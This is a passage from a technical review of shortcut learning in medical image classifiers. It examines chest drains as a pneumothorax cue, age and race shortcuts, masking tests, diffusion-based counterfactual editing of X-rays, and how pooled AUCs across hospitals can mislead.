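Varying the strength of the training correlation means training new networks for each strength. The extra training is worthwhile when a team must decide how much imbalance to accept in a dataset it is still collecting, because the tolerable level ranged from below 0.25 for the photoacoustic devices to about 0.70 for the digits (equivalent to 85% of images following the correlation). It is also necessary for comparing remedies. One remedy that Müller and Berens tested, which trains a network to hide the cue from an opposing classifier, was competitive for drusen when 95% of the training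 images followed the correlation but not when 98% did. A test at a single strength would have ranked it too high or too low, depending on the strength chosen.

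## Do shortcuts already present in hospital images show up in the same way?

A chest drain, the usual treatment for a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), predicts the label much as the planted letters did. But a letter can be added to any X-ray, while a drain is there because a doctor decided the patient needed one. X-rays with and without drains may therefore differ in the disease itself, which makes their AUCs harder to interpret.

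### Two early drain studies

The best-known result comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a public copy of CheXNet, a 2017 network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test cases for drains. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, and 80% of the cases had a drain. The overall figure is misleading for clinical use, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is already being treated.

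These numbers are not quite consistent. If positives with and without drains are compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. If 80% of positives had drains, the overall AUC would be 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would require about 59%. Pedersen and colleagues list drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax cases in their NIH test set, or 63%, based on labels from non-experts. The 80% may be too high, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend on it.

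In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues found a similar gap with networks trained on CheXpert. They built three test sets, each with 300 positives and 300 negatives. Drains were present in half of the positives in the first set, all in the second and none in the third. The AUCs below are for networks developed on 24,000 images.

| Test images | Half of positives with drains | All with drains | None with drains |
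|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

The gap between the last two columns is 0.080 on CheXpert and 0.156 on the NIH images. From the first hospital to the second, performance fell by only 0.036 for cases with drains, but by 0.112 for cases without. This would be expected if the network relies on drains, since a drain looks much the same in any hospital, but it would also happen if the cases with drains were more obvious. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images only narrowed the CheXpert gap from 0.104 to 0.080.

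### The missing fourth combination

X-rays fall into four groups, depending on whether they show a pneumothorax and whether they show a drain. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested only three of these groups, because none of their negatives had a drain. Their set in which every positive has a drain resembles a shortcut test set, and their set without drains resembles a real test set with no cue in it. An adversarial test set would also need X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

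The simple model of skill (d) and reliance (b) can fill the gap only by making an assumption. If pneumothoraces with and without drains are equally easy to see, the AUCs in the table imply a b of 0.42 on CheXpert and 0.68 on the NIH images. The adversarial AUCs would then be about 0.67 and 0.47. But suppose the cases with drains are easier to see, which raises their scores by a further amount s. The AUC for those cases is then

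AUC(with drains) = F((d + s + b)/√2),

and the data reveal only the sum of s and b. A network that ignored drains completely could produce the same table if s were large enough.

Testing on negatives with drains would answer this question. The within-class comparison described earlier, applied to the scores of negatives with and without drains, gives an AUC of F(b/√2), which doesn't depend on d or s. Such patients exist because doctors also use drains to remove fluid, and leave them in for a while after a lung has re-expanded.

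Shortcuts such as chest drains are hard to find in hospital images because the large public collections do not come with drain labels. In 2020, Graf, Sitek and colleagues, in *Detection of missed pneumothorax on chest x-rays*, named the lack of methods for recognising chest tubes as a notable limitation of earlier work. Sourget and colleagues later trained a network to label drains, but the human labels they trained it on covered only X-rays with a pneumothorax. When they applied it to X-rays without one, it labelled drains in 10,494 of 22,931, or 46%, according to counts from Pedersen and colleagues. In a collection from Munich that people labelled by eye, the share was 13%. Hospitals differ, but 46% is hard to believe, so the network probably reports drains that are not there. Pedersen and colleagues also found drains that it had missed.

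### Is it the drain or the size of the pneumothorax?

The Munich collection was built to answer this question. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020) introduced 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, with labels for drains and for the size of each pneumothorax. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, report CheXNet's performance on them. They grouped the positives by the widest gap between lung and chest wall, and compared each group with negatives with or without drains.

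When only the negatives had drains, the AUC was 0.593 for pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 0.483 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.550 for those over 2 cm. When only the positives had drains, it was between 0.801 and 0.875 in all three groups. Size can't explain this gap, because it appears within each size group. Drains were about equally common in the three groups (72%, 76% and 72%), so the treated pneumothoraces in Munich were not generally larger. Treatment may have shrunk some of them before the X-ray.

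The network had learned to detect both pneumothorax and drains, and the two roughly cancelled out. This gave an AUC near 0.5, which usually suggests that a network has learned nothing. Whichever sizes are paired, the simple model gives a b between about 0.4 and 0.8 and a d between about 0.6 and 1.0. The drain therefore mattered much less than the planted letters did to the supervised network, but it was enough to make the network useless for untreated patients on a ward where many others have drains.

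Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that some negatives with drains may be mislabelled, because the patient may still have a little trapped air that no radiologist can see on the X-ray. A high score for such a patient would be correct but would count as an error. Rueckel and colleagues think that networks probably can't detect this air either, in which case it would not affect the scores.

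They also tried to reduce the network's reliance on drains by outlining the pneumothorax in the training images, so that the network learns where the disease is as well as whether it is present. An intermediate network, with outlines for 47% of its positive training cases, had an AUC of 0.767 for cases with drains and 0.601 for cases without. The final network, with outlines for all its positive training cases, had an AUC of 0.892 with drains and 0.831 without.

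The gap shrank by 63%, from 0.166 to 0.061, but part of that comes from better detection of pneumothorax, since AUC differences shrink as detection improves. If the whole gap is due to drains, b fell by only about 40%, from 0.67 to 0.39. Even that drop may not be entirely due to the outlines, because the final network also trained on X-rays from several other clinics, and about 3% of its training images came from the Munich hospital itself.

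### Testing all four combinations

Two studies from late 2026 use small test sets with 25 patients in each combination of pneumothorax and drain. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained networks on data in which 75% of the positives had a drain and 75% of the negatives had none. The table gives the networks' AUCs before any attempt to reduce their reliance on drains, with CheXNet's AUCs from Munich for comparison. For MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which are large pretrained medical models, they kept the model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top.

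| Network and X-rays | Drains only on positives | Drains only on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| CheXNet, Munich | 0.801–0.875 | 0.483–0.593 |

The AUC of 0.226 shows that a natural cue can push performance well below chance, as a planted one does. It probably exaggerates how much networks rely on drains in ordinary data, because the CheXpert drain labels came from another network, and Kina and Petersen kept only the X-rays to which that network gave its highest and lowest drain scores. The remaining drains were presumably easy for a network to recognise. In SIIM-ACR, a public pneumothorax collection in which people labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.496.

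Kina and Petersen then adjusted the trained networks' scores separately for X-rays with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. This brought the CheXpert DenseNet to 0.73 on both test sets. The adjustment doesn't change the order of scores within each group, so the network must already have been able to detect pneumothorax, but drains had affected its scores more than signs of pneumothorax did.

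For MedImageInsight, the adjustment reversed the gap, with 0.730 when only the positives had drains and 0.893 when only the negatives did. Either the correction was too strong, or pneumothoraces with drains were harder to see in these X-rays, perhaps because treatment had shrunk them. Size labels like those from Munich could help decide between these explanations. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

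In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues used a more extreme training set in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, where all 576 positives had a drain and none of the 576 negatives did. They trained a linear classifier on the features of RAD-DINO, a fixed X-ray model. Its accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. With 25 patients per group, that is about 8 correct answers instead of 14. Since the classifier got little more than half of its worst group right even with balanced training, much of the failure comes from its weakness at the task rather than from drains.

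Penalising the classifier's response to drains closed most of the gap with balanced training. Fel and colleagues also had a language model pick out suspicious image features without drain labels, and it chose drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Penalising these features matched or slightly outperformed balanced training in several cases. Drains may therefore not be the only shortcut in these X-rays, and a test that varies only the drain would miss any others.

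### Shortcut testing for age and race

Unlike a letter, age is hard to add to an X-ray, and it can be a legitimate clue, because many diseases become more common as people get older. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore keep the test images as they are and vary the network:

1. Train a network to predict a finding, such as pleural effusion, and add a second output that predicts age from the same internal features.
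2. Vary how the age output affects those features during training. A positive setting makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age information out. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings with five random seeds each, which gave 125 networks.
3. Measure how much age information each network encodes, by freezing its features and training a simple predictor of age on them. A large error means that little age information is left.
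4. Measure how much each network's rates of correct detections and false alarms change with the patient's age. This is the measure of unfairness.
5. Check whether the networks that encode less age are also fairer.

In the NIH data, patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without. The rank correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.224, so networks that encoded less information about age tended to be slightly fairer. When Brown and colleagues dropped patients from the training data to widen the age difference to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.668. When they matched the ages, the correlation was 0.116 and no longer statistically significant.

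The same experiment shows that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it much. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose features predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the networks trained on age-matched data, and by 47% in those trained with the wide age gap. Someone who measured only age prediction would have judged the two groups to be equally at risk.

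A network that identifies skin conditions gave a less clear result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness, and Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the missed cases. Other possible causes are that acne looks different in older patients or that there were too few examples of acne in that group. However, the correlation between age encoding and fairness was −0.177 (p = 0.07) for acne and −0.224 (p = 0.02) for effusion, where they do conclude there was a shortcut, and these results are too similar to support opposite conclusions.

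The evidence is stronger for race. On CheXpert, networks that encoded more about whether a patient was Black or White were less fair in detecting an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.469. Some of the alternative networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

Shortcut testing has a narrower aim than an adversarial test set. Brown and colleagues count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their test indicates whether a training method produces such shortcuts, but not how large the effect is. It also requires training many networks, so a hospital can't apply it to a finished product whose training data it doesn't have.

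### How much can a network read from an X-ray?

Brown and colleagues built on earlier evidence that X-rays reveal more about patients than their diseases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to predict patient attributes from X-rays of 1,296 people with acute respiratory failure. The AUC was 0.97 for having a pacemaker, 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for obesity. In the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection, a network predicted whether patients were on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone predicted Medicaid status equally well, so the network may only have been estimating age.

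Jabbour and colleagues then tied each attribute completely to a diagnosis in the training data and tested on patients for whom the two were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training without the link. For pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Linking pacemakers to heart failure did not lower the AUC, even though pacemakers were very easy to detect. However, only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the test set had just 111 patients, so this result is too uncertain to show that pacemakers are harmless.

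They also measured how well the heart failure score predicted the attribute. On a test set where age and heart failure are unrelated, a score that ignores age should give an AUC of about 0.5 when age is treated as the label. This check for reliance needs only the existing scores and a record of the attribute. However, it isn't a pure measure of b, because in the simple model the AUC also moves closer to 0.5 as the classifier gets better at detecting the disease, even if b stays the same.

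As a remedy, Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data without the link, froze its features, and used the linked data only to train the last layer for heart failure. With age as the shortcut, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Palepu and Beam had instead kept features learned with symbols and trained a new last layer on clean data, but the model still relied on the symbols to some extent.

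### Hiding the relevant anatomy

Masking requires knowing only where the disease should be visible, whereas the tests so far require a suspected cue. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs in 93,203 X-rays from PadChest. They did each once along the lungs' outline and once with a rectangular box.

Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the whole box blacked out still had AUCs of at least 0.74 for all five findings, and about 0.85 for pleural effusion. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of X-rays with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 abnormalities. One of these was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden. The rest of the image evidently contains cues that a doctor would not use. But these networks had nothing else to learn from, so their AUCs don't show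 that a network trained on whole X-rays uses those cues.

Tests of a network trained on whole X-rays give more direct evidence. Its AUC for effusion was 0.86 with the lungs removed along their outline and 0.47 with only the lungs left. This difference may not come from shortcut use, because an effusion is fluid around the lungs, and cutting along the outline may well leave the fluid in the first image and remove it from the second. With the whole box around the lungs visible, the AUC was 0.91.

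The retina images in the same study at first seemed free of shortcuts. The task was to detect glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and changes the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc were close to chance (0.58 with the outline and 0.44 with the box), while those trained and tested on only the disc reached 0.78.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc for one class at a time, as in shortcut and adversarial test sets. Enlarging this area in the glaucoma images by the smallest amount raised the AUC of the network trained only on discs to 1.0. The network had apparently learned to treat a large disc as a sign of glaucoma, although size alone does not indicate the disease. The enlargement also revealed a rim of tissue absent from the training images, which may explain part of the jump. Still, the result suggests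 that a shortcut can lie inside the relevant anatomy, where masking the rest of the image does not remove it.

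## Can image editing produce matched pairs for real artefacts?

An image editor might let researchers test chest drains and pacemakers in the same way as pasted symbols. It would add the device to a patient's X-ray, or remove it, and leave the signs of disease unchanged. Any difference between the classifier's scores for the two versions would then come from the device, not from differences between patients.

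Such pairs are also practical because testers can measure the change in score without knowing whether the patient has the disease. If the diagnoses are known, the pairs also supply the shortcut and adversarial test sets.

### How a diffusion model edits an X-ray

Most current image editors are diffusion models. Developers train one by adding random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. The network can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To edit a real X-ray, the program adds only part of the noise, so the broad anatomy survives, then removes it while a text prompt or a classifier steers the image towards the requested change.

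Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used a classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on the images, and train a classifier to recognise the device. This classifier is separate from the diagnostic network under test.
2. Add noise to the patient's X-ray, up to step 160 of 400.
3. At each step back, estimate the finished image. If x is the noisy image, e the estimated noise, and a a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise grows, the estimate is (x − √(1 − a) e)/√a.
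4. Work out which pixel changes in this estimate would push the device classifier towards the opposite answer, with a penalty for departing from the original X-ray. Shift the next step in that direction.
5. During the last 80 steps, mark the pixels where the estimate differs clearly from the original, widen the marked area a little, and restore the original everywhere else.

The estimate in step 3 makes the method fast. An earlier method generated a complete image at every step and took about 12 hours for 1,000 photographs of faces, compared with 46 minutes for the new one.

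The mask in step 5 keeps the edit small, but it doesn't guarantee that the edit is in the right place. The mask follows the editor's changes, so if the editor starts to reshape the heart, the heart becomes part of the editable area.

### What the pairs showed

Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the device. At 50%, the device was unrelated to the diagnosis. They then edited every test image to add or remove the device and recorded how much the predicted probability of disease changed.

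| Diagnosis and device | Positives with the device in training | Average fall after removal | Average rise after addition | Average change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
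| Pneumothorax, drain | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The changes grow with the strength of the link, as they should. The last column is a poor measure on its own because it ignores whether predictions rose or fell, so the averages that keep the direction are easier to trust. The cardiomegaly network trained without a link still changed its predictions by 0.12 on average, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so most of that figure probably reflects disturbance from the editing rather than reliance on pacemakers.

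When every positive training image had a drain, the network clearly relied on drains. Its AUC was 0.98 on test data with the same link between drains and positive labels, but 0.65 on balanced data. It is therefore suspicious that removing drains lowered its predictions by only 0.04.

The most likely explanation is that the editor often failed to remove the drain. In a separate test on X-rays with devices, the edits changed the predicted probability of a device by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. A tester who saw only the 0.04 figure could easily conclude that the network ignored drains.

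### When the editor has learned the same link

An image-editing model learns what X-rays look like from collections in which drains and pneumothorax occur together. When it removes a drain, it may also remove the pneumothorax, because a typical X-ray without a drain shows no pneumothorax. A sound classifier would then rightly lower its pneumothorax score, and the tester would mistake the drop for reliance on the drain.

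The error could be large. Suppose an editor removes the disease in 30% of its edits, and a classifier that ignores drains lowers its score by 0.6 whenever the disease disappears. Its score would fall by 0.18 on average, more than the 0.14 in the table for pacemakers at 75%.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse problem. When they prompted an editor to remove a pneumothorax, the chest drain disappeared too. Choosing the editable area automatically didn't help, because the masks often included the drain as well as the pneumothorax, or the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

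The solution uses two masks based on human annotations. The prompt acts only inside the edit mask, which covers the pneumothorax. At every step, the program restores the original content inside the keep mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the image can change slightly to avoid a visible seam. This works only when the drain and the pneumothorax don't overlap much.

With this method they made 628 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, from a collection whose real test set had only 16 such images. A classifier trained on that collection was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, so it reported a pneumothorax in about four out of five edited images. The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the real set contains both classes and the edited set contains only negatives.

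Faulty edits could have caused the first network's errors, so Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second network, trained on another collection to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it. The second network was right on 93.7% of the real images and 81.7% of the edited ones, which rules out faulty edits as the main cause of the first network's errors. They attribute its 12-point drop to mild reliance on drains, but leftover signs of pneumothorax would have the same effect.

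Weng and colleagues had no hand-drawn masks. They trained their device classifier only on images with the disease, so that it couldn't use the disease to recognise the device. The diffusion model may still have learned the link between the two. Reassuringly, the cardiomegaly network trained on balanced data hardly changed its average prediction when the editing removed pacemakers. If the editing had often shrunk the heart too, that prediction should have fallen. But the network's AUC was only 0.73, so it could have missed subtle changes.

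Training the editor on data without the link between drains and pneumothorax would remove the cause of the problem. But this requires many X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, and a researcher who had them could test the classifier on them directly.

### Adding one disease and watching the scores for others

The suspected cue can also be another disease. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a finding to a normal X-ray from a short prompt, by combining a generator trained on Boston X-rays with a general image-editing program. If adding a lung mass raises a network's score for hernia, the network is probably responding to signs of illness in general.

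A radiologist and a radiology resident assessed 800 edited X-rays, 400 each, without knowing the prompts. They judged about 93% realistic. Six findings appeared in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the X-rays for which they were requested. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and lung nodules in only 70%, so Cooke and colleagues dropped both. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so their standard for "realistic" is unknown.

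Cooke and colleagues then tested four networks. Two came from the open-source TorchXRayVision library, one trained on four public collections and the other on the NIH X-rays alone. The other two, Ark+ and Google's ELIXR-B, are large pretrained models. To put the networks on a common scale, they converted each score to its percentile among that network's scores for the whole collection.

All four models changed their scores for unrequested findings. ELIXR-B reacted strongly, especially for pneumonia and edema, where the scores rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ reacted least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

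Some of these rises in the cardiomegaly score may be correct, because the readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays for which edema was requested, and in 35% to 50% of those for each of the other findings.

The editing process may also have contributed, because the comparison was between untouched originals and images that had passed through the generator. Both ELIXR-B and Ark+ tended to predict edema whatever finding the editor had added, as would be expected if they were responding to something common to all the edits. Ark+'s strong response to masses in particular is harder to explain this way.

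Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. For five of six findings, its AUC on real X-rays from PadChest was 0.01 to 0.11 higher than that of the TorchXRayVision network trained only on NIH images. Unrelated findings also changed the new network's scores much less, although it sometimes overcorrected and scored a finding too low when another was present.

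### Measuring whether an edit is complete and confined

In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) count an edit as valid only if it passes four checks: the program produced a usable image, the requested change is present, there is no unintended change elsewhere, and the image has no serious structural faults or artefacts. They check for both the requested change and unintended changes because an editor could avoid unintended changes by returning the X-ray unchanged, or could make any requested change by redrawing the whole chest.

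The editor runs two denoising processes on the same X-ray, one with the editing instruction and one without. At each of 50 steps, a learned map sets how much of each version to use at each location. A final mask, calculated from the maps from later steps, restores the original pixels outside the edited area.

They tested the editor on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six diseases. It made the requested change in 97.4% of cases, changed something else in 0.8%, and passed all four checks in 93.5%. On the same requests, RadEdit passed all four checks in 82.7% of cases and changed something else in 7.0%. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image reviewed results for 240 requests, and judged 93.3% valid for the new editor and 82.1% for RadEdit.

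A single measure is not enough to evaluate the edits. In one variant, they removed the part of the training that rewards completing the request. The error in protected regions fell slightly, from 0.0075 to 0.0071, but the share of valid edits dropped to 77.8%.

These edits changed diseases, so the 93.5% doesn't measure how often the editor can remove drains. But an editor that removes a pneumothorax and keeps the devices can supply the missing combination of a drain without the disease. This editor validly removed the pneumothorax in 170 of 182 requests, and across all types of request it preserved the devices in 476 of the 480 X-rays that had them.

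Editing the devices themselves seems harder. Xing and colleagues report a success rate of 72.9% for device edits on Brazilian X-rays. The classifiers used to measure success had an AUC of only 0.74 on back-to-front images, so some of the apparent failures may be classification errors.

### Four conditions for a usable edit

The edit has to change the cue, or the test will underestimate reliance on it. Human readers can check whether the cue changed, as can a detector that played no part in the editing. The classifier that guided the edit is unsuitable for this check because most failures occur when its prediction flips too early and it stops guiding the edit, as Weng and colleagues found. Independent classifiers can also disagree. Xing and colleagues used six to assess the same attempts to add or remove an effusion, and the success rate ranged from 32% to 47%. The ranking of the editing methods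 hardly changed, so such classifiers are better for comparing methods than for measuring how often one succeeds.

An edit that changes the cue must leave the disease unchanged. To check this, readers can compare the two versions without knowing which is the original, or a disease classifier that doesn't rely on the cue can score both. Xing and colleagues trained separate effusion classifiers for front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays for this check, so that direction could not influence the result. After edits that switched the apparent direction, these classifiers' predictions matched the original diagnosis in 73% of images, compared with 81% after edits to sex and 83% after edits to age. Some of the changed predictions in their test for reliance on direction may therefore reflect changes to the effusion itself.

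**The edit must change only the artefact.** Otherwise the tester may blame the drain for the effect of, say, a text marker that vanished with it. Testers can check for other changes by measuring pixel differences in regions chosen independently of the editor. Afaq and Raza warn against using the editor's own mask for this, because the program has copied the original pixels outside the mask, so the error there is always zero. Testers can also reverse the edit and see whether the original X-ray returns.

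**The editor must leave no trace that the classifier could react to.** People can't confirm this by looking at the images, since a network may detect changes they don't see. A better check is a null edit, which passes the X-ray through the editor without requesting a change. If the classifier's score changes, the classifier is reacting to the processing. The tester can then compare the edited image with the null edit instead of the original, so both images contain much of the same trace.

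Traces are a particular risk with X-rays from hospitals that were not in the editor's training data. Pérez-García and colleagues found that editing such images without masks could remove side markers and reduce contrast, and they suspect that the editor makes the images look more like its training data. Editing out a drain might then also remove the marks that identify the hospital.

### Compared with symbols and natural subsets

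A pasted symbol, such as a letter, meets the four conditions almost automatically, but a network's response to it is little evidence of how the network responds to a drain. Natural subsets contain real drains, but the comparison is between different patients. Editing keeps the patient the same and uses a realistic cue, but researchers have to check its validity again for each editor, cue and hospital. On current evidence, pacemaker removal is credible enough to use with a control model, but a small effect from drain removal means little without proof that the drains are gone.

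Even a few real cases can help check edited ones. The first classifier tested by Pérez-García and colleagues had an accuracy of 17.9% on edited X-rays. If that figure is realistic, the classifier should get about 3 of the 16 real X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax right. If it got 13 right, the edited images would be the more likely cause of the low accuracy.

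## What do averaged results hide?

A study that tests five findings on three test sets at two hospitals, with five training runs, produces 150 AUCs for a single network design. Most papers print averages instead, which are easier to compare but can hide the differences the tests are meant to reveal.

### One finding can cause most of a fall

On the real test set, fine-tuning on clean images lowered the label-averaged AUC from 0.872 to 0.814 for Palepu and Beam's supervised network trained with symbols. The AUCs for the five findings did not all fall slightly, though a reader who saw only the averages would probably assume so.

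| Finding | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.867 | 0.638 | −0.229 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.838 | 0.830 | −0.008 |
| Consolidation | 0.922 | 0.917 | −0.005 |
| Edema | 0.864 | 0.830 | −0.034 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.868 | 0.851 | −0.017 |
| Average | 0.872 | 0.814 | −0.058 |

Atelectasis accounts for about four fifths of the total drop across the five findings (0.229 of 0.293). The average of the other four fell only from 0.873 to 0.857.

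It is unclear why atelectasis fell so far. The fine-tuning images were apparently good enough to learn from, because the same fine-tuning raised the control's AUC for atelectasis from 0.807 to 0.844. But both fine-tuned CLIP-style networks also ended up at about 0.64. There was only one network of each kind, so the fall could even be an accident of a single training run. A developer who knew about the fall could check the atelectasis labels or repeat the training, but the average of 0.814 doesn't show which condition to check.

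Atelectasis also accounts for most of the supervised network's lead over the CLIP-style one on real images. Among the fine-tuned networks originally trained on clean images, the lead is 0.055 with atelectasis included and 0.018 without it.

On the adversarial set, fine-tuning raised the supervised network's average AUC from 0.001 to 0.012. The gain came from edema, whose AUC rose from 0.000 to 0.060, while the other four AUCs stayed at 0.002 or below. The average alone could be mistaken for the start of a slow recovery.

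Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way, because it mostly reflects the common classes. The network in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) sorted retinal scans into four classes with 95.03% accuracy and found 96% of the scans with drusen. But a quarter of the scans it classified as drusen showed something else, mostly a healthy retina or abnormal new blood vessels.

### Why a pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC at every hospital

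In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays) from the US and the UK. Its AUC was 0.838 on the US test exams and 0.892 on the UK ones, but 0.945 on both together, which they call the AUC paradox.

The paradox arises because the pooled AUC also compares women from different countries, which neither country's own AUC does. Let u be the UK's share of the cancers and v its share of the non-cancers. A randomly chosen cancer comes from the UK with probability u, and a randomly chosen non-cancer with probability v, so there are four kinds of pair. Let A(UK, US) be the share of correctly ranked pairs in which the cancer is from the UK and the non-cancer from the US, and define the other three in the same way. Then

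AUC(pooled) = u(1 − v) A(UK, US) + (1 − u)(1 − v) A(US, US) + uv A(UK, UK) + (1 − u)v A(US, UK).

Kallus and Zhou give a version for any number of groups. A(US, US) and A(UK, UK) are the ordinary AUCs for the US and the UK.

The test set had 102 cancers among 11,593 US exams and 590 among 1,880 UK exams. So u, the UK share of cancers, is 590/692, or 0.853, and v, the UK share of non-cancers, is 1,290/12,781, or 0.101. In about 77% of the pairs, the cancer is therefore from the UK and the non-cancer from the US.

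Knowing the country is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly. A program that ranked every UK exam above every US one, and gave exams from the same country equal scores, would have a pooled AUC of 0.876 without looking at any images. That is higher than the network's AUC on the US exams.

Zech and colleagues had found the same pattern with pneumonia. Their network, trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815. Pooled tests on public chest X-ray collections run the same risk, since Rafferty and colleagues' network could tell four of these collections apart almost perfectly.

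### Recovering the AUCs between countries

Tsue and colleagues also compared the two countries directly. In their bias-aligned subset, the cancers are from the UK and the non-cancers from the US, and in their bias-conflicting subset it is the other way round. The AUCs of the two subsets differed by 0.367. That gap, the pooled AUC and the AUCs of the two countries are enough to solve the formula for both unknowns:

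0.945 = 0.767 A(UK, US) + 0.133 × 0.838 + 0.086 × 0.892 + 0.015 [A(UK, US) − 0.367].

The solution is about 0.98 for the bias-aligned pairs and 0.61 for the bias-conflicting ones. The next table shows the same calculation for a second network. Tsue and colleagues trained it on data with equal numbers of cancers from each country and equal numbers of non-cancers from each country. For that network the gap was 0.092.

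| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Pairs | Share of pairs | Original network | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 6,779,690 | 76.7% | 0.98 (recovered) | 0.93 (recovered) |
| US | US | 1,172,082 | 13.3% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 761,100 | 8.6% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| US | UK | 131,580 | 1.5% | 0.61 (recovered) | 0.84 (recovered) |
| Both | Both | 8,844,452 | 100% | 0.945 | 0.920 |

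We can check the recovered values using the simple model of normally distributed scores. If all groups have equal spread, the z values of the two AUCs between countries must have the same sum as those of the two AUCs within countries, because both sums depend on the same four average scores. The sums are 2.25 and 2.22 for the original network, and 2.49 and 2.48 for the other, so the recovered values fit the reported ones well.

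In the same model, UK exams scored about 1.20 standard deviations higher with the original network and 0.35 higher after balanced training. Some of this shift may reflect the patients, since the UK women were about six years older on average. But both networks were tested on the same exams, so differences between the patients can't explain why the shift shrank. Most of the original shift must have come from how the original network was trained.

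When comparing a US exam with cancer to a healthy UK exam, the original network gave the healthy exam the higher score in more than a third of pairs. This barely affects the pooled AUC, because such pairs make up 1.5% of the total. It doesn't show up in the separate AUCs for the two countries either, since a shift that affects all UK scores equally doesn't change their order. In practice, though, a single cut-off for both countries would flag too many healthy women in the UK or miss too many cancers in the US.

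### Choosing by the pooled AUC

Tsue and colleagues trained a third network with the same balancing but without diagnostic exams, which are done to investigate a symptom or a suspicious finding. They tested all three networks on the same set of screening exams.

| Training data | Pooled | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
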